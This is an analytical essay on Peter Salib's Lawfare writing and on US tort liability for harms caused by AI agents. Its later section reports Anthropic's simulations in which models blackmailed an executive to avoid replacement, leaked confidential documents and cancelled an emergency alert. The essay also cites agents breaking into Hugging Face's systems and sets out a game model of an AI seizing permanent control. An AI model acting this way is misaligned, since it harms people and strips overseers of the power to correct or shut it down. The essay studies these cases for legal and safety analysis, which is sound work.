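# Peter Salib's Lawfare writing on liability for harms caused by AI

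## What Salib has published in Lawfare, and the law it concerns

Peter N. Salib is an American law professor who writes about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. He is an associate professor at the University of Houston's law school and co-directs the Center on AI Law and Risk. Lawfare lists his fields as constitutional law, economics and AI. Daniel Filan (2025) also introduced him, in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, as law and policy adviser to the Center for AI Safety, which published a 2023 statement in which leading AI researchers and company heads warned of the risk of human extinction from AI.

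Salib published his main Lawfare pieces on AI between March 2024 and October 2026. Most are about whether AI systems will escape human control. They discuss liability, or who must pay when a system does harm, only in passing, and none is about tort law, which lets people who have been harmed seek compensation in court from whoever is responsible.

### The Lawfare pieces, 2024 to 2026

The earliest piece, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), is a research agenda by eight authors, including Salib. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco the previous August. The agenda lists questions in eleven areas of law but does not answer them. One of the questions on private law is how tort law should assign liability for harm that AI systems cause.

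In May 2024 came a long paper of his own. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputed a standard step in the case for expecting catastrophe from AI. On the usual account, a system able to improve itself will do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The improved system then improves itself again, and the process ends with something nobody can control. Salib replied that most systems with this ability would have good reason to hold back, since an improved AI endangers its unimproved original much as it endangers people. (He uses words like "reason" and "fear" as metaphors: a system that pursues goals capably will act as if it had them.)

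The argument depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its maker intends. Salib imagines a system that makes paper clips, AI1, which could build a more capable successor, AI2. If AI2 earns credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same steel and the stronger one wins. AI1 could instead judge both systems by a shared measure of success. The danger would remain, because training often instils a goal that merely accompanied the intended one. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had fewer keys than chests. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into clip shapes and AI2 to value casting them, and they would then obstruct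 each other. Even an exact copy could become a rival if the goal it inherited referred only to its own output.

Salib thinks that whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that learned alignment first could improve itself without limit, but Salib thinks this unlikely because he ranks alignment as the hardest of the three and recognising the risk as the easiest. He therefore expects systems of roughly human ability to see the danger well before they can remove it. He also argues that such systems could jointly resist pressure to race ahead, citing work in algorithmic game theory which suggests that AIs can cooperate more easily than humans can. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least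 if AIs have their way."

That proviso is important. In the accompanying podcast, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib pointed out that the leading companies are deliberately building systems that will be good at improving AI. An AI's reluctance would protect people only if the AI could act on it. He also granted that a system slightly more able than humans might solve alignment faster than they do. He drew the modest policy conclusion that his thesis weakens the case for drastic measures and makes ordinary safety testing, such as that then proposed in the California bill SB 1047, look more worthwhile.

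The paper's argument does not involve liability, but the podcast shows how a lawyer approaches the subject. Salib compared the developer of an AI system (the company that trains it) to the owners of a firm, who cannot write into a manager's contract everything they want the manager to do and avoid. Lawyers call this a principal-agent problem and have long designed rules for it.

By January 2025 Salib was more worried. In *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer*, Salib (2025) argued that two safety studies and a new OpenAI model, o3, all from the last weeks of 2024, had made the loss of human control over AI considerably more plausible. He thought the best reason for calm before o3 was that AI systems were not clever enough to outwit people, and that this was becoming less true. He also argued that society could not wait for conclusive proof of the danger, because the proof would be an AI that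 had already escaped control. The essay does not discuss compensation.

The essay that comes nearest to liability is *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), published that July. Salib ends it by arguing that law which holds only humans responsible will begin to fail as AI systems act on their own. He does not discuss tort law there or in the September 2026 podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026). The podcast is about an incident in which OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, and the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

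In the most recent piece, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the United States cannot both hold back Chinese AI permanently and expect China to agree to a joint slowdown. They reason that if China faced permanent second place, it would do better to refuse and try to catch up. They therefore propose that Washington offer to lift its restrictions on computer chips in exchange for a deal under which both countries slow down. The deal's terms would include a ban on using AI to automate AI development. LawAI, a legal research institute, also carries the text. The proposal is in slight tension with the 2024 paper, in which AI systems' own interests limited self-improvement, because it relies on the two governments to limit what companies and states would otherwise continue.

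### What the harmed company would have to prove

Salib takes no position in these pieces on which kind of tort liability should apply to AI. But his claim that existing law will begin to fail is hard to judge without knowing what that law requires of a person who sues. Suppose a developer sells access to an AI agent, and a customer uses it to gather market data. The agent meets an obstacle, breaks into another company's servers and corrupts the files on them. That company has never bought anything from the developer or signed anything with it. Apart from the customer, this is close to what happened to Hugging Face.

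The company cannot sue the agent, because the law currently imposes duties on persons, including corporations, and AI agents are not persons. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI to follow the law to telling a cow to do so. The possible defendants are therefore the developer and the customer, and the developer usually has more money and more control over how the agent behaves.

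The ordinary claim would be for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The company must prove all four parts of the claim.

The company with the corrupted files must show that the developer owed it a duty of care. For much of the 19th century, its case would have failed here, because courts generally let people sue the seller of a harmful product only if they had a contract with that seller, a restriction known as privity. Catherine Sharkey's Lawfare essay *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early 20th-century case about a defective car. Previously, only the dealership that bought the car from Buick could sue Buick, but the decision allowed the driver to sue too, as well as a pedestrian whom the car injured. The company is in roughly the same position as the pedestrian, but it still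 has to persuade the court that harm to outsiders like itself was a foreseeable result of carelessness in building or releasing the agent.

The company must next prove breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. It might argue that the developer never tested how the agent behaves when it meets an obstacle, or gave the agent network access that the task did not need. Breach is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because the evidence is in the developer's own records and there is little settled practice against which a court could measure a developer's care.

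To prove causation, the company must show that the damage would not have happened without the developer's lapse. The claim fails if the agent would have broken in even after thorough testing. The company must also show that the lapse made this kind of harm likely. A developer would probably answer that the customer chose the task, or that no one could have predicted the agent's method, though the second argument gets weaker with every publicised break-in by an AI agent.

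The company must also show damage, and it can put a figure on the cost of repairing the servers. Its claim for sales lost while the servers were down is more doubtful, because many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss where the claimant has suffered no injury to person or property. Courts have also differed over whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, which can decide a case about harm done through software.

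Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Outside product cases, American courts apply it mainly to a short list of unusually dangerous activities. The textbook example is blasting with explosives. It would be hard to persuade a court to add running autonomous AI agents to that list. If a court did, a company suing the developer would still have to prove causation and damage, but it would not have to search the developer's test records for a mistake.

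Products liability, the rules that make manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, falls somewhere between the two. According to Sharkey, courts developed a strict version in the mid-20th century because mass production had hidden manufacturing from the public. A consumer hurt by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle could hardly find out what had gone wrong on the assembly line, while the manufacturer could test its bottles and spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices. In 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of the law, adopted strict liability for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

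The bottle had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departed from its own blueprint. Liability for such defects remains strict, but that would rarely help the company with the corrupted files, since the agent that broke in was probably running as the developer had built it. The company would more likely allege a design defect, which is a fault in the blueprint. Most courts decide such claims by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness, and some require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger. Here that might be an agent that asks the customer before entering any system it has no permission to use. The company could also allege that the developer failed to warn of risks that were not obvious, a claim courts judge by what was reasonable. But the warning would have gone to the customer, so the company would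 need to show that the customer would have heeded it.

For the claims most likely to matter with AI, products liability is much less strict than its reputation suggests. Its advantage for the company is that the argument focuses on what was wrong with the agent. Sharkey favours this approach partly because developers' internal practices are so often opaque.

All this assumes that an AI agent is a product. Courts have traditionally limited that term to tangible goods and judged services, such as those of doctors and accountants, by the standard of negligence. Software fits neither category well. Sharkey argues that courts should consider the purpose of product liability rules and allow a claim when the thing at issue exposes society to grave and widespread harm. She thinks AI meets this test because it operates at a large scale. Some courts have already allowed product claims against social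 media platforms over their recommendation algorithms. But Sharkey is arguing for what the law should be, and the company could not count on a court agreeing with her.

The customer's role complicates the claim but does not necessarily defeat it. Sharkey draws on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of bare-metal equipment could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She infers that a developer may be liable for dangers that arise from what others do with its model, if it had reason to know of them. The precedent is narrower than her inference because it arose under maritime law and concerned equipment that needed the added part to work, whereas an AI agent can do useful work without breaking into anything.

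The developer will also have a contract with its customer, which may well cap the developer's liability, forbid unlawful uses and require the customer to cover outsiders' claims. The contract does not bind the company with the corrupted files, which never agreed to it. A ban on hacking in the terms of use may be evidence that the developer took some care, but a court could still find that care inadequate. If the company wins, the contract can settle whether the developer or the customer bears the cost. But if the customer promised to reimburse the developer and then goes bankrupt, the developer still owes the company whatever the court awarded.

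## How far the threat of lawsuits can make AI developers careful

Salib's Lawfare writing covers tort law mainly through questions in the 2024 research agenda. Arbel and colleagues asked who should be liable for harm that AI systems cause, including when a system has no human user, and whether some autonomous systems should be liable themselves, as corporations are. They also asked how liability could limit large-scale risks, and how limited liability, which stops shareholders from losing more than they invested, affects the release of dangerous AI.

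Other Lawfare authors considered this question for large-scale risks. In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should support regulation but cannot replace it. Three months later, the law professor Gabriel Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should be the main means of governing AI. Salib took no part in the exchange, but his later argument about the failure of existing law has to be read with it in mind, because it concerns how well law that holds only humans responsible works while humans still make the decisions.

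### The incentive to prevent harm

AI developers earn their money from customers, but many of the people their systems could hurt are not customers. A dissatisfied customer can switch to a competitor, but a company whose files were corrupted by someone else's AI agent has no business to take away from the developer. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. The textbook remedy, which Weil applies to AI, is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it.

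Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of damage to strangers. If the strangers bear the loss, the developer has no financial reason to prevent it. If the developer must compensate them, its expected loss is $5 million, and it gains from any precaution that costs less than it saves in damages. No official has to prescribe the precaution. Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability* that nobody has to settle beforehand how dangerous AI is either, whereas a legislature writing safety rules can hardly avoid doing so.

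This account fits strict liability better than negligence. Under negligence, a developer may owe nothing if no known precaution would have prevented the harm, so it gains little by looking for a new one. Weil compares this to a case in which someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver could have driven a lighter car. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, not whether they should have built the system at all.

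Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who wrote the May 2024 essay with two others, thinks this underrates negligence. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of an AI model the same way. He searched for cases in which a developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's misbehaviour, and found none; the developers instead said they had been careful. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a blatant malfunction alone, which would spare victims much of the search through the developer's records.

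That answer is good for a release that was plainly too risky, but weaker for one that looked reasonable at the time. In the second case, the developer has a fair chance of escaping liability under negligence, so strict liability still gives it more reason to pay for safety research whose results nobody can yet require.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Both rules do much less to make a developer careful when the damage would exceed what the developer can pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) illustrates the scale of large disasters with an estimate of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and one of $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States.

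Suppose a firm can pay at most $100 billion and runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, is $10 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the firm's expected payment by only $0.5 billion, so a firm that looked only at its own costs would not take it.

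When a catastrophe would bankrupt the firm, negligence can be a stronger incentive than strict liability. Suppose the same precaution cost $0.8 billion, and a court would find the firm negligent for not taking it. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the firm's expected liability by only $0.5 billion, less than the precaution costs, because the firm would still have to pay if a catastrophe happened. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability and saves the full $1 billion. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release.

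The advantage is limited, however, because no firm will spend more to avoid liability than it expects liability to cost. Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures costing $10 million would cut the risk to 1%, and comprehensive ones costing $200 million would cut it to 0.1%. On these figures, negligence would give the developer far too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures, though Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive would be significant. A developer that stops at the basic measures expects to lose at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, and would have to spend another $190 million to avoid that loss.

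### The 2024 exchange

Van der Merwe and two colleagues saw several advantages in tort law. It already applies to developers without any new statute. It can deal with each case on its facts while regulators are still updating their rules, and courts across many states are harder to lobby than one agency. But they thought that if society had to choose between the two, it should probably choose regulation over tort law.

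One of their reasons, as just described, was that damages cannot deter a harm that would cost more than the company is worth. They added that judges sometimes cut back liability they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate", so a victim might not collect even what the company could afford. Weil agreed that existing law deters very large harms too weakly, but he proposed changing how courts calculate damages.

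The two sides disagreed more sharply about who knows enough to judge the risk. Tort law leaves that judgment to the developers, and the 2024 essay warned that the companies most eager to release powerful models may be those that most underestimate the danger. The essay argued that all companies developing such models should have to take certain precautions, whatever they believed about their own models. It also questioned whether judges and juries had the expertise to assess a developer's care. Weil replied that regulators know less than the companies do and must act earlier than a jury, which at least sees how a particular system failed. He argued that nobody can write rules that would make AI safe at any level of ability. This is a strong objection to rules about how to build a model, but it has less force against requiring companies to test their models and report the results, since a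 regulator can demand a test without knowing the result in advance.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that developers would pay for all the harm their systems do while collecting only part of the benefit, and might therefore hold back systems that are good for society overall. In response, Weil proposed subsidising the benefits directly while still charging developers for the harm. Ramakrishnan has since given an example of the problem. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it may help defenders more. Under strict liability, its developer could have to pay for the attacks and would earn nothing for most of the attacks the model helped prevent. A subsidy could correct this only if a government agency could estimate how many attacks the model had helped prevent.

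The essay also raised the concern that courts make new law slowly, because a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment and most viable claims settle first. Weil accepted this and said that legislatures should write the liability rules, because developers respond to the damages they expect and not only to those that courts have already awarded. His plan therefore gives up one advantage of tort law, which is that it needs no new legislation. The idea still has supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, whose *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill for strict liability.

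Weil also conceded that tort law can't reach some harms. Election interference, for example, rarely injures a particular person in a way that a court can compensate. In another of his examples, Chinese developers learn enough from a model Meta has published to catch up, and OpenAI releases something dangerous in its hurry to stay ahead. No court would make Meta pay for that, and Weil thought some direct regulation of openly published models might be needed. In the essay's more everyday example, someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of AI may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company's.

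### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil calls harms that would bankrupt a developer uninsurable risks. A court cannot collect damages for such a catastrophe, so he proposes that it charge the developer for the risk earlier, when the same system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The court would do this by awarding punitive damages, which are added on top of compensation.

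Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages.

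The $2 billion award is too small unless an accident of this kind was certain to happen and to end in a judgment. A developer with a one in ten chance of paying it would treat it as a cost of $200 million. To have the intended effect, the award must equal the expected harm that the developer would otherwise ignore, divided by the chance that it will have to pay.

The firm with $100 billion ignores $9 billion of expected harm. If its system has a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident that the firm can afford, punitive damages of $90 billion for that incident would add the missing $9 billion (10% of $90 billion) to its expected liability, so the firm would face the whole $10 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halves the chance of both the incident and the catastrophe then saves it $5 billion, so it will buy the precaution. The result changes if the precaution affects only one of the two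 risks. The table leaves out the ordinary damage done by the smaller incident.

| What the $2 billion precaution halves | Expected saving to society | Expected saving to the firm | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk, with no punitive award | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Both risks, with a $90 billion award | $5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Catastrophe risk only, with the award | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
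| Incident risk only, with the award | None | $4.5 billion | Yes |

In the last case the firm spends $2 billion to prevent the accidents that would have exposed the danger, without removing the danger itself. The firm must also be able to pay the award. If the chance of an incident were 5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the firm has.

Weil acknowledged that his plan would work badly if small accidents were unlikely, or if the cheapest ways of preventing them did little to prevent catastrophes. He saw no strong reason to expect either, but his own example gives a strong reason to expect the first. He noted that the system in the clinical trial could have done far more harm if it had concealed its misalignment until it had a bigger opportunity. A system that did so would cause few small accidents for a court to punish.

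Weil's proposal also faces considerable legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil would have to persuade judges or legislators to drop that requirement. The punitive award in his clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. A statute giving developers fair warning of larger awards might help, but it could not override that guarantee.

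### Insurance and shared liability

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their models gain dangerous abilities. A developer would then pay for the risk from the day it released the model. In the example, insurance for the full $1 trillion would cost at least $10 billion. The precaution would lower the fair price by $5 billion, so the firm would gain by paying for the precaution, provided that the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen and could pay if it was wrong.

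Neither condition holds at present. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, or 0.03% of $1 trillion. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover and checked their customers' security only superficially, although people had expected cyber insurance to make companies more secure.

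Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, consider such worries exaggerated. Existing policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning them, and they expect AI-specific cover to grow as cyber cover did. Cyber cover is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Similar growth is plausible for everyday AI losses, but less so for a trillion-dollar loss. Until someone will insure a loss that large, requiring developers to be fully insured would work as a ban. Weil accepts that, under such a requirement, a developer that can neither buy cover nor raise the capital to insure itself could not release the model.

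CSIS would have Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, loosely modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which nuclear operators insure themselves up to a limit. Weil had already rejected that model for AI. If the public bears everything above the limit, the developer again ignores the worst outcomes. (He was arguing against a position that van der Merwe and colleagues had hardly taken. They mentioned the act only as an example of a legislature rewriting liability law.)

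If a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, Friedman would make the other leading companies cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it was. He takes the idea from the state associations through which US insurers pay claims against a failed insurer. Victims would receive more, and the companies would have a reason to watch one another.

If the firm in the example has nine competitors of the same size, together they would have just enough to pay the remaining $900 billion. Their combined expected loss is $9 billion, and the firm's precaution would reduce it by $4.5 billion. The firm still saves only $0.5 billion, so it will buy the $2 billion precaution only if its competitors press it to or contribute the missing $1.5 billion. No competitor would contribute the $1.5 billion alone, because each saves only $0.5 billion. Friedman expects companies to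 solve this by making safety agreements, which he would exempt from antitrust law. The companies would need to see much of one another's work, even though they are rivals in a race.

Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A company could buy the precaution without changing any of these, so the formula would not reward it for doing so. Sharing the cost could also lead a company to take more risks. Friedman's simplest protection against this is to make the company spend everything it has before the others pay anything, although he thinks it may sometimes be better to keep the company alive, for instance if it is close to a breakthrough in safety. He also points out that the scheme depends on the underlying law, since there will be little to share if courts rarely find AI companies liable.

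### The objections of 2026

Strict liability may be worse than negligence for the people it protects, even when a developer can easily pay for the harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover of their own. When a company's liability insurer pays for the same injury, people are paying for two policies, because the company passes on its insurance costs in its prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication, so it could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer, unless the extra safety was worth more than the cost of the extra insurance.

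Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) offers grounds for a reply to Geistfeld's objection. Health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so their customers have no financial reason to avoid those products or demand safer ones. For physical injuries, Logue thinks the companies that make and deploy the AI should have that incentive instead. He would pay victims fixed benefits through a scheme like workers' compensation. Whether the added safety is worth the added cost is a question of fact, and the answer probably differs between, say, self-driving cars and medical software. Geistfeld's objection is also weaker for victims who may not be the developer's customers, such as the company with the corrupted files. Neither argument helps much with catastrophes, because Geistfeld's concerns injuries that people insure against and Logue's requires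 the risk to be insurable.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also make developers less careful in some respects. A company that investigates the dangers of its model creates documents that a victim's lawyer can later use to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, so it may prefer not to investigate. This happens in other industries too, but he thinks it matters more with AI because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Liability can also favour the riskier way of releasing a model, which is to publish it for anyone to download. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep records that link an attack to the model. If the model is downloadable, victims will find that link much harder to prove.

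A developer facing bankruptcy over a disaster it caused may also take even greater risks before it loses the lawsuit, since it has little left to lose and only a very large profit could save it. Weil's punitive damages could have the same effect. After paying $90 billion, the firm in the example would have $10 billion left, so it would bear only 1% of the cost of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

The 2024 essay suggested some ways to counter developers' reluctance to investigate their risks. Legislators could require developers to study and document those risks, tell courts to count such work as evidence of care, or adopt strict liability for certain risks, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan now considers strict liability a partial solution at best, because records would still help to prove causation and justify punitive damages. This objection applies especially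 to Weil's plan, since a developer whose own tests put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would have supplied the main evidence for the $90 billion award.

Ramakrishnan suggests reversing the incentive by imposing extra damages on developers that failed to investigate, and in some cases making their directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent inspectors the power to check that they do.

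## Salib's argument that holding only humans responsible will fail

Those who disputed how far tort law can make AI developers careful assumed that the defendant would be a person or a company. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, a Lawfare essay of July 2025, Salib argued that rules that hold only humans responsible "will begin to fail". AI systems pursue goals, he wrote, and will use harmful means when those seem likely to succeed. Traditional regulation assumes that a human operator is in charge and answers for what happens, but companies increasingly deploy AI systems to act independently, much as they use employees or contractors. Salib concluded that law should start giving AI systems incentives directly. One possibility he mentioned was to impose legal duties on them or give them legal powers, as the law does with corporations.

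Most of the essay is evidence that AI systems will do harm to reach their goals. The claim about law takes up three paragraphs at the end.

### The Anthropic study of June 2025

The evidence comes from simulations run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Salib reports that its researchers told each of 16 language models that it was working as a company's email agent. They usually gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, and let it read the company's email and send its own. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Five leading models, each from a different company, tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs.

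In another scenario, the model faced no threat, but its employer had adopted plans that conflicted with its assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked it for confidential documents. All 16 models leaked documents in some runs, at rates from 4% to 100%. In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time. In control runs, where nothing gave the models a reason to misbehave, the only misconduct was one leak by one model.

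Salib acknowledged that the researchers had deliberately left the models few options. Some emails showed, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and Salib thought many models would otherwise have tried persuasion before blackmail. He also acknowledged that the models may have recognised that they were being tested, especially in the server room. This did little to reassure him, because models that suspected a test misbehaved less, which suggests they might behave worse in real use. That inference is reasonable, but a contrived story may also lead a model to play the part the story seems to call for, even if the model never mentions a test.

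The percentages describe models from 2025 or earlier, and they differed greatly between versions. Claude Sonnet 3.6 leaked documents in at least 99% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in only 4% and never cancelled the emergency alert. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a model released in late 2026 would do such things. But simulations are no longer the only reason to worry. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's real systems.

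The difference between the two Claude versions also matters for liability because it probably comes from how Anthropic built them. A developer that had to pay for such harm would have a reason to find the cause.

### Guilty minds without consciousness

Salib applies the criminal law term mens rea, or guilty mind, to the models' conduct. The term distinguishes a deliberate wrong from an innocent mistake. He uses it because the models did harm when it served a goal or prevented their replacement, and almost never otherwise. He does not claim that they are conscious or have real intentions. Before drafting its threat, GPT-4.5 wrote that its best strategic move was to exploit Kyle's personal situation. Salib thinks any court would treat such a note from a human blackmailer as proof of intent. He concedes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so he also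 relies on the contrast with the control runs.

This matters little to a negligence claim, which depends on whether the developer took enough care, not on the model's aims. If anything, the published study helps the victim's case, because it makes blackmail by an AI agent easier to foresee.

Mens rea matters more to Salib's proposal for incentives. If a system changes its behaviour when the consequences change, the law might be able to influence it by attaching consequences to what it does. The study supports this only in part. Models did respond to the threat of replacement, but they did so by committing blackmail, and the study doesn't show whether the prospect of a fine would have stopped them.

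### Why damages cannot deter a system that owns nothing

Salib had already been working on that question with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They summarised their answer for Lawfare in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024). They give the full argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), published in the *Virginia Law Review*, where they ask how law could prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

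Suppose a court ordered the AI agent that corrupted another company's files to pay $1 million. The agent has no money, and anything it earns belongs to its owner, so the order would take nothing from it. A judgment-proof company, by contrast, can still lose everything it has. The court could threaten to have the agent deleted instead, but the owner is free to delete it anyway and will want to once a better model is available. Salib and Goldstein conclude that punishment would leave such a system no worse off than it already expects to be.

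They illustrate the problem with a game between humans and an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. For humans, "attacking" means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently depriving humans of the power to do any of these things. The numbers in the game are only illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
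| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does not. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Humans would put the AI to work for them instead of destroying it, and would give it part of the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. The AI will obey only if it receives more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met when there is 5,000 to divide. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, humans who gave the AI 1,000 would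 keep only 2,999, so no division would work. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would have to give something up every day to keep it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims. They think political rights are probably unnecessary. Under a contract, an AI could, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A contract in which humans and AIs promised never to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges it has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

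This calculation gives future gains the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that dropping this assumption would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But more exchanges would not always be enough. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total could never exceed 3,000, however many took place. The argument therefore requires exchanges to be frequent or valuable enough to outweigh impatience.

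It also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think humans could still have something to sell long after AI systems surpass them at every task, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on lesser work. They also accept that peace is not guaranteed even then, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses, and had nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason not to attack.

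The proposed tort right would let an AI sue people who damage it. An AI's duty to compensate people it harms is separate, but owning property would make that duty enforceable because the AI would have something to lose. Courts could then match the size of a penalty to the offence or bar an AI from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons. The penalty would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. This resembles Weil's plan to charge developers for catastrophes that did not happen, except that the AI would pay.

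### Strict liability and the employer's duty to pay

Suing the humans behind an AI system may work even if suing the system itself is pointless today. Strict liability does not require that any human chose the harm. Similarly, even careful employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Since Salib compares AI systems to employees, one could reply that whoever deploys an AI agent should be liable for it as an employer would be.

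Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, respond with an example about Wal-Mart. Suppose an employee goes on a killing spree, and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. It often makes sense for Wal-Mart to pay, for instance if it could easily have prevented the killings by hiring or supervising staff better. But Wal-Mart cannot know every employee's intentions or watch all of them constantly, whereas the employee can prevent the murders simply by not committing them. The same is true of AI agents, they argue, because checking every decision an agent makes could cost more than the agent is worth.

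The example is a good argument for also having some way to influence the agent, but it does not show that liability for humans would fail. Without checking every decision, a business that had to pay for all the harm its AI agents did could use fewer of them, give them less access to other people's systems or buy them from a developer with a better safety record. The developer can do even more because it trains the model, which gives it far more influence over the agent's character than Wal-Mart has over its employees' characters.

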